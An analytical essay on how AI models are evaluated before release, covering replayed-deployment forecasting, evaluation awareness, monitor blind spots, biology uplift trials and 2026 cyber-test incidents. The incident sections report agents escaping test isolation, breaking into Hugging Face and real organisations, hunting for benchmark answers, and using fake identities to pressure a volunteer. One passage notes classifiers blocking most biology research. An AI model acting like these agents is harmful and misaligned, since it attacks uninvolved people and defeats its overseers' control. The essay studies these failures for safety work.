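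By July the simulation had improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 in the model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. That figure measures the quality of the simulation, not the accuracy of a forecast. OpenAI had also made forecasts before releasing GPT-5.5 in April, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. OpenAI then changed the simulation too much to check those forecasts fairly. So by July, GPT-5.4 was still the only release for which anyone had compared blind forecasts with the outcome.

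For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old model's real rates. This is sensible because an error that affects both simulations equally cancels out. OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and about as large a fall in harmful responses on mental health.

Even a perfect copy would leave some error, because the real rates change over time. In many categories the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during the deployment. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

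### Whether the model noticed the replay

Replayed conversations trigger little evaluation awareness. The researchers measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real or a test. They also searched the reasoning behind the original model's replies for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how it was being overseen.

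| | Live conversations | Replayed | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning says it is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests included staged opportunities for sabotage, programming tasks and a mathematics exam. They were easy to recognise, mostly from signs such as exam-style questions. Most of the live conversations that the copy mistook for tests seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

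In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a commenter asked what makes the model mention a test during a replay. Someone replied by pointing to surprises, such as a tool returning an error or a file changing since the model last read it, and suggested that live conversations contain more of them. That would explain why the model mentions tests less often in replays than in live conversations. If so, the lower rate is another small sign that replays don't fully reproduce live conversations.

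These results are encouraging for measuring everyday behaviour. They are less helpful for tests about catastrophe, because a tester would again have to invent a scenario in which the system could cause one.

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because an agent may use its tools hundreds of times and each result depends on the state of other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. The researchers therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They gave that model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some network services.

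OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 sessions from its own staff, replaying GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.5. To check the realism, it showed a third model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the third model picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the model did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing. A more capable model might still see the difference, and such tests will have to be realistic enough to fool later models.

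OpenAI used an early version of this replay to assess GPT-5.5 before release. A monitor rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4. For both the new model and the old one, 0.01% of sessions reached level 3 and none reached level 4. However, when OpenAI tested how the monitor would treat a new type of misbehaviour, by removing one from its instructions, the monitor gave level 3 to fewer than half of the cases that deserved it. It rated 95% of them at level 2 or above, but OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed levels 3 and 4.

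### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have ChatGPT's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, which is a Bayes factor of about 1.8 by the same conversion as before.

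*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. When tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the chats were years older than the behaviour.

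Forecasts from the public data were much less accurate for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Nearly all forecasts were within a factor of 11, so a few very large errors probably explain the gap. WildChat contains little that resembles agents' work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were just a single greeting.

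Outsiders usually can't read a model's raw reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because it's hard to tell that an answer conceals uncertainty without seeing the reasoning behind it.

Outside evaluators can therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of how a chatbot will behave, but it is least useful for agents, which are a bigger worry for anyone concerned about catastrophe.

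Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies by how often a judge saw anything wrong in their replies. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes situations to draw out behaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. Such close agreement is odd, and Sheahan and Carroll don't know what explains it. Models that behave well in small matters may also behave well in large ones. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failings, such as made-up facts, in which case it reveals less about high-stakes behaviour than the tool's purpose suggests. Until someone finds out which explanation is right, a good overall score on a test for catastrophic behaviour is only weak evidence about that behaviour in particular.

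Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have repeated the main comparison, and only a company with its own large collection of private conversations could do so properly. Press coverage has made the method look stronger than it is. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and 54% figures for direction but omits that the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than the old rates.

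### Why the factor of 12 doesn't apply to catastrophes

The factors of 12 for realistic tests and 1.2 for artificial ones are for judging whether a common kind of misbehaviour will become more or less frequent. They don't measure how often a test would miss a way for a catastrophe to happen, so they don't carry over to a deployment plan that might allow one.

The method can detect only misbehaviour common enough to show up in a sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. OpenAI says red-teaming and targeted tests remain necessary for rarer faults.

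The replay also has no adversary. Its users wrote their messages to an older model and can't react to the new one's replies. A more capable model may attract people the old one couldn't have helped, and a scheming model might wait for an opportunity that never arose in the earlier conversations. The difficult prompts predicted average behaviour poorly, but a search for the worst case has to use unusual inputs, so the study doesn't support replacing red teams with random samples.

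Most importantly, the researchers could check their forecasts. Thousands of people could use the model, and some of them could get a fake search, without disaster, so the researchers were able to learn that one forecast was 21 times too low. If a developer put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and was wrong by the same factor, the real chance would be 2.1%, and most likely nothing would reveal the mistake until it was too late to correct it.

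One part of the method carries over. A company that plans to test a new model in a mock-up of its servers could first run its current model there and compare the model's behaviour with the logs of its work on the real servers. If the current model's everyday behaviour in the mock-up differs from the logs by a factor of 20, the company has little reason to trust the mock-up's results for the new model. A close match would be only modest support, because the mock-up could still be wrong about anything the current model never does.

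## When question tests and real tasks disagree: the biology trial

Nobody can check a test of biological danger against real attacks, as a company can check a mock-up of its servers against logs from the real ones. AI developers therefore rely heavily on question tests, which they can rerun cheaply for every new model. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that such tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In 2025 the question tests gave alarming results, but a laboratory trial that summer, with models from the same period, gave much less alarming ones.

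### Models that outscored virologists

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting practical laboratory work with viruses. Its makers developed it with 57 virologists and wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. To get a question right, a person or model has to pick every correct statement from a list. According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

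*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the experts on the questions without images. The best model score on those questions had more than quadrupled since late 2022.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* explains why people took this as a warning. The risk of misuse has stayed low because few people have had both access to dangerous viruses and the practical skill to work with them. If a model can supply the skill, more people can cause harm. The test also seemed harder to dismiss than a textbook quiz because it covers tacit knowledge, the know-how that people seldom write down. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain such weapons.

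Later results were higher still. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave the virology questions to novices without a science background. The novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI models, compared with 22.2% for experts. On many of the study's other tests, the models did better alone than with a novice's help. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* page lists only one model, with a score of 60%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) placed another new model, Beam, among the highest scorers on the questions without images.

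### 153 novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people do the work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks. The participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

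The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use only the internet. All participants had four hours of training in using AI but none in the laboratory methods. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main comparison in advance. The AI companies' Frontier Model Forum provided part of the funding and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

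The main comparison was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI.

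They then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been with more completions.

| Test | Study | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
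| Virology questions | Zhang and colleagues | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Cell culture | Hong and colleagues | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Three core tasks | Hong and colleagues | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Typical laboratory task (estimate) | Hong and colleagues | – | – | 1.42 |

Both studies used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between model generations can't explain much of the gap. But the studies differed in their participants as well as their tasks. Only ten novices answered the virology questions in Zhang and colleagues' study, and none had studied science, while most of the novices in the laboratory study had.

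### What nine completions can show

If two more people in the AI group had finished the core tasks, that group would have come out ahead. With nine completions in total, the trial could easily have missed a large effect.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference, which statisticians call 90% power. Far fewer people finished in both groups than expected. Only 6.6% of the internet group did, and at that rate the trial had just 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise to about 12.4%. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have had a 27% chance of missing the effect.

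A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help. It would happen at least 95% of the time if AI had no effect and 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, so its Bayes factor in favour of no effect is about 1.5. By a rough calculation, the exact counts favour no effect over doubled odds by a factor of about 2.4, because the AI group did slightly worse. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 70% confident that AI had no effect. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, also notes that the high failure rate in both groups reduced the trial's power.

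The planning formula shows how large a trial would have been needed. If a share *p* of people succeed without AI and *q* with it, the number needed in each group is about

n = 8.57 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where 8.57 corresponds to 90% power and a 5% false alarm rate in a one-sided test. With *p* at 6.6%, detecting a doubling to 13.2% takes about 350 people per group. Detecting a 1.4-fold rise takes about 1,800 per group, or 3,600 people in all, each spending 156 hours in a laboratory.

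Realistic tests often have this problem, because difficult tasks produce few successes to compare. If half the people succeeded without AI, about 100 people per group would be enough to detect a 1.4-fold rise. Researchers can therefore learn more from a trial of the same size if they measure intermediate steps that many people reach, as Hong and colleagues did. But researchers who do this have to argue that people who get further are more likely to finish.

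For the typical task, the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with no effect and with more than a doubling. But if AI had raised success in the laboratory as much as it raised scores on the virology questions, the ratio would have been far outside that interval.

### Why the laboratory results were milder

Question tests require no hands-on skill, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because people learn techniques more easily by watching them. But the need for hands-on skill doesn't neatly explain the results by task. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more people managed it than expected, and AI helped most clearly there. In another task, the models' frequent wrong technical answers were part of the problem.

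A laboratory robot could also replace some of the skill, though a novice would still need access to one. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found in *ABC-Bench* that an OpenAI model from 2025 could write working instructions for one in three laboratory checks.

Participants may also have used the models badly. Some hardly used them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, but that comparison was also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models often do better alone suggests that novices don't use all of the models' ability. But a forecast about novices should take bad use into account, so it makes the trial misleading only if attackers would use AI better than the participants did, or if people in general are getting better at using it.

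Using harmless, separate tasks in place of a real attack could distort the result in either direction. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project, so success looks easier than it would be. The trial also left out planning and buying, where AI might help more than it does with laboratory work.

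The trial's short length is a more serious limit. Participants had 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, while the uplift model in a misuse safety case has to allow for attackers who persist for months. The AI group led at nearly every step, which suggests that more of its members might have finished with more time, although being ahead in the early steps wouldn't help anyone who couldn't do the last one.

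Of these explanations, only model age gets stronger every month. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and warned against using them to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Earlier studies show how quickly such results can go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a small, non-significant advantage on written tasks, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. Zhang and colleagues then found a large advantage on digital tasks with models from 2025. The tests differed, but it would have been wrong to treat the earlier results as permanent.

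The same caution applies to the laboratory trial and to Zhang and colleagues' study, since no participant in either used a model from 2026.

### Anthropic's judgements on newer models

Anthropic uses two levels for the chemical and biological dangers of its models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new kinds of weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, its definition used to refer to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, but now requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording sounds like a higher threshold, so judgements made before and after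 it may not be comparable.

In 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached CB-1. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's assessment, one reason was that the model could give "specific, actionable information" that might save even experts substantial time. The model had also reached the top of many of the tests. Anthropic has since treated Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too.

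This doesn't contradict the laboratory trial. The models are newer, and a developer can decide to "treat" a model as CB-1 when choosing safeguards, without proof that novices would succeed. But good information is closer to what question tests measure than to finished laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' participants had good information for at least some of their tasks, and few of them finished.

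Anthropic has not judged any of these models to have reached CB-2. In June, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", as quoted in *Claude Fable 5*, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The most recent judgement, made in November for Mythos 5.2, rests partly on an exercise in which teams of experts worked with the model for up to 16 hours. According to results thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

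Most participants also said they could not have completed the task in time without the model. That is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the people without AI became more confident that it would have helped, while those who had it became less confident that it did.

The low feasibility scores are better evidence, since a team that can't write a feasible plan is unlikely to carry one out. But a real team would have far more than 16 hours. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what score would have changed its mind, and doubts that the method would give warning of a sudden advance.

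The novice trial has little bearing on experts. A trained scientist already has much of the hands-on skill that novices lack, and is more likely to notice when a model is wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

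### When a cheap test is good enough

Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on a biology question test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is highly ambiguous. Suppose a model that would greatly help novices in a laboratory has a 95% chance of outscoring experts on the questions, and a model that wouldn't has a 60% chance. Someone who starts with a 20% estimate that a given model would greatly help should raise it only to 28% after a high score, but lower it to 3% after a low one.

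In red teaming, a success is usually stronger evidence than a failure. The reverse is true of question tests about laboratory work, because answering the questions is easier than doing the work. A model that fails the questions will probably fail to help with the work too, but one that passes may or may not be able to help.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers elicited the model's full knowledge and an attacker would have to get that knowledge from the model. A low score doesn't rule out help from other sources, such as specialised biological design tools. When both conditions hold, a developer can reasonably skip the laboratory trial.

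The best models now score too high for that. Their developers can treat the danger as not ruled out and add safeguards, but these also hinder harmless research. Claude Fable 5.2's classifiers block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and organisations have to apply for access to the less restricted Mythos. To learn whether the danger is real, developers need laboratory trials with current models and enough participants. Ho and Berg suggest running them about every six months instead of for every release. If each trial took as long to run and publish as Hong and colleagues' did, its results would appear about two months after the next one began.

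## When a realistic test does harm, and how other fields avoid it

The novices in the biology trial worked with harmless materials, so a mistake could do little more than ruin a sample. A cyber test is harder to make harmless. Giving an agent real tools and a real internet connection shows more about how it would behave in deployment, but also lets it attack people who have nothing to do with the test.

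The statistics of rare events make the problem worse. By the rule of three, testers need 3,000 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that an agent attacks outsiders in fewer than one run in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 1,000, they should expect about three attacks in those 3,000 runs. The expected number is the same whatever rate they want to rule out, because ruling out a lower rate takes proportionally more runs. Testers can accept about three incidents if the behaviour is a rude reply, but not if it is a break-in.

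### Three accidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, on systems it meant to keep off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

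Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the cybersecurity benchmark. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Either way, they were trying to pass a test. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models, datasets or applications.

OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, and OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May.

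OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests were meant to run in isolated, fictional networks, but an outside company's misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. Six runs were involved, four of them against the same organisation, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The earliest was in April, so Anthropic had gone more than three months without noticing.

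The three models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research prototype. Paganini (2026) notes in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

The third accident happened at AISI. It had given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the agents could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. The test compared two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

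In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. By then, the agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days, because nobody had built a real-time monitor for the test.

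AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the test.

### What the accidents prove

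A successful attack in a simulation always leaves doubt about whether it would have worked in the real world. The accidents remove that doubt for the steps the agents completed, because the agents got into Hugging Face and the three organisations, which had real defences and no warning. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task conclusively establishes a lower bound on a system's abilities, but that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. That uncertainty is now smaller for break-ins at real companies, because agents have shown the ability in that setting.

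The accidents are even stronger evidence on whether a model would attempt to attack outsiders. Nobody had ordered these attacks, although the agents had been told to hack something else. Someone who had put the chance of such an attempt at 20% should now raise it, possibly to nearly 100%, which would multiply their estimate for any chain of events that requires one by up to five. AISI described the behaviour in its own tests as "possible, sustained, and new".

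The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. It is hard to believe that all three cases were stunts. Hugging Face did its own investigation of the intrusion. GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, confirmed that the agents in AISI's test had broken its terms of service, and AISI had no product to sell.

Defenders had mixed success in these incidents. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible, but two of the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing. In AISI's case, a careful volunteer stopped the worst attack, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it only in a secure environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

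AISI and Anthropic later investigated whether Mythos 5 had attacked real people only because it classified them as part of a simulation. AISI gave the model a summary of its earlier actions and let it continue. AISI then edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The model often went ahead even after agreeing, when asked, that doing so would be harmful.

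In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often justified an attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, which is reasoning biased towards the conclusion that lets the task continue. The model first attacked the project when the people were real. One could argue that it may have been right to doubt what it was told in the later replay, since a replay is a kind of simulation.

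*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic replayed part of the transcript with different models. From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The original agent was already well on its way to the attack at that point, so the 83% is weak evidence of how often a fresh run would get that far. But the difference between models shows that the situation was not the only cause of the attack.

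### What they leave open about catastrophe

None of the agents was trying to cause mass harm or gain lasting power, which fits METR's findings from the spring. The incidents show that an agent can harm strangers in pursuit of a narrow goal. This could be enough for a catastrophe if the goal required interfering with a power grid, but an agent solving a benchmark has no obvious reason to do that.

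We also can't infer from the incidents how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use. Agents took unsanctioned action in 8% of AISI's runs, but broke into real organisations in only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs. The first rate is almost 2,000 times the second. AISI's runs had open internet access and a hard task, and a large share of them used Mythos 5. Most of Anthropic's runs presumably had no route to the internet, which made a break-in impossible. Neither rate applies to a company whose agents have limited internet access and easier work.

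Even within AISI's test, the numbers are less informative than they look. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 combined runs. But one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so the nine runs were not independent. A single agent's line of activity accounts for most of the 19 actions. For the five models that didn't misbehave, zero in 44 runs is still consistent with a pooled misbehaviour rate of up to about 7% (the approximate 95% upper bound from the rule of three).

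Both developers argue that their normal safeguards would have caught the behaviour. The contents list of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes a section on how its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, and Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the attack in AISI's test immediately. These claims are plausible, since testers had switched off or reduced the safeguards in both cases, but nobody tested either claim at the time.

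The incidents may also share a cause. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the Israeli company Irregular was the outside tester involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If so, there were fewer separate failures than companies affected. AISI's case was different because AISI had opened the connection itself and no agent tried to escape the sandbox.

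### What the accidents cost

AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests in August and resumed most of its testing at the start of October. During the pause, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. The accidents therefore made some of the best evidence unavailable when people had particular reason to want it.

Before resuming, AISI made three changes with the help of the National Cyber Security Centre. Testers now have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default. AISI also added monitoring that can flag or block forbidden actions during a run. Finally, it now requires test designers to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

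Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly paused its internal ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Its outside testers must now use hardened sandboxes without internet access and monitor runs continuously. Before testing, they must have the model search the sandbox for holes under close human supervision. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

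OpenAI went further after another agent reached the internet during training in September. It paused training of its most capable models, then restarted on 1 October with no live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can browse instead. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation".

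Stored pages are probably good enough for testing whether an agent can look something up, but the agent can't use them to message a stranger and get a reply. A test with only stored pages would have missed the most surprising thing AISI saw, an agent trying to deceive real people. Testers can restore some of this interaction by having another model play the strangers, as AISI did in its simulated supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra, but this leaves more doubt about whether the agent recognised the simulation.

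A sealed test environment also has to be tested. OpenAI kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and had AI agents attack them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every connection, which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network. It now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet or escape, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and no longer relies on isolation alone.

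These exercises use the actual models to attack the actual barriers, so a successful attack puts the model on the internet, just as the original accident did. Somebody has to be watching when that happens. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, said of AISI's incident that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

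### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades when testing plants' defenses against armed attack. In a force-on-force exercise, a trained mock force attacks a working nuclear power plant and the plant's own guards defend it. Both sides use laser equipment instead of live ammunition. The attackers win if they reach and pretend to destroy a "target set", a group of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor's fuel.

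The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, evaluates these exercises. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires one at every plant at least every three years. During the exercise, a second set of guards with real weapons protects the plant, and referees follow the fighting. If the attackers win, the plant must promptly strengthen its defences.

The attackers don't need to destroy anything, because engineers can calculate what would happen to a reactor without its cooling pumps. The exercise tests whether a particular group of guards would stop a particular attack, which nobody can calculate.

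David Orrik, an NRC security specialist, told Congress in 2002 that 37 of 81 exercises had revealed a significant weakness, meaning that a real attack could have damaged the reactor core and released radiation. The NRC's annual reports to Congress under the 2005 law show that mock attackers have won only a small share of exercises since then. The public versions don't name the plants that lost.

Security at the plants improved after September 11, 2001, but a falling failure rate could also mean that the exercises were too easy. In 2003 the GAO, Congress's audit office, severely criticised the older exercises. Plants had gone about eight years between them and had added guards or barriers for the occasion, and the mock terrorists had not been trained to fight like terrorists. The NRC later shortened the interval and introduced better-trained mock attackers, but in 2004 the industry hired the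 security company Wackenhut to supply them. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants, so it was in effect testing its own work there.

Guards have also learned too much about a test beforehand. In 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that two of the defenders' supervisors had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before an exercise at Y-12, a department nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. The guards' good performance was therefore weak evidence that they could stop a real attack.

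Even honest advance notice makes a win weaker evidence that a guard force is good. Suppose a good force wins 95% of exercises whether or not it knows the date, while a careless one wins 50% of surprise exercises but 90% when it has two months to prepare. The good force is 1.9 times as likely as the careless one to win a surprise exercise, but only 1.06 times as likely to win an announced one. A test that a model recognises as a test has the same weakness.

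The NRC has to give notice of a mock attack, because guards with live ammunition might otherwise shoot a mock attacker. It also needs time to arrange the second shift of guards and the referees. It is reasonable to give up surprise to keep the test safe, as long as nobody treats a win by the guards as a win against a surprise attack.

The rules limit the attackers too. Their numbers and weapons have to stay within the "design basis threat", the official description of the attack that a private guard force must be able to defeat. The description excludes attacks by aircraft. A plant that wins every exercise has shown that it can handle the threat described, but readers have to judge whether a real enemy would stay within those limits.

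### Attacks on live banking systems

European financial regulators require something closer to a surprise attack. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, large financial firms chosen by the authorities must undergo a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years, unless an authority changes the interval. Skilled testers attack the live systems behind the firm's critical services, using the methods of attackers known to threaten it. The active part of the attack lasts at least 12 weeks.

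A small control team inside the firm manages the test with specialists from the supervising authority. Most of the firm's staff, including its security team, don't know about it. This avoids much of the problem that advance notice causes at nuclear plants. A bank can test its security team without warning because a team that mistakes the testers for criminals will disconnect a computer rather than shoot someone.

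Several rules limit the damage:

- The control team assesses the risks in advance, and the authority approves the scope and the plan.
- The testers must have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.
- The control team can suspend the test if it threatens data, equipment or services.
- Afterwards, the testers help undo their changes and securely delete passwords and other data they obtained.

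The rules build on TIBER-EU, a European Central Bank framework that prohibits destroying equipment, changing data in an uncontrolled way, endangering critical services, and threatening or bribing employees.

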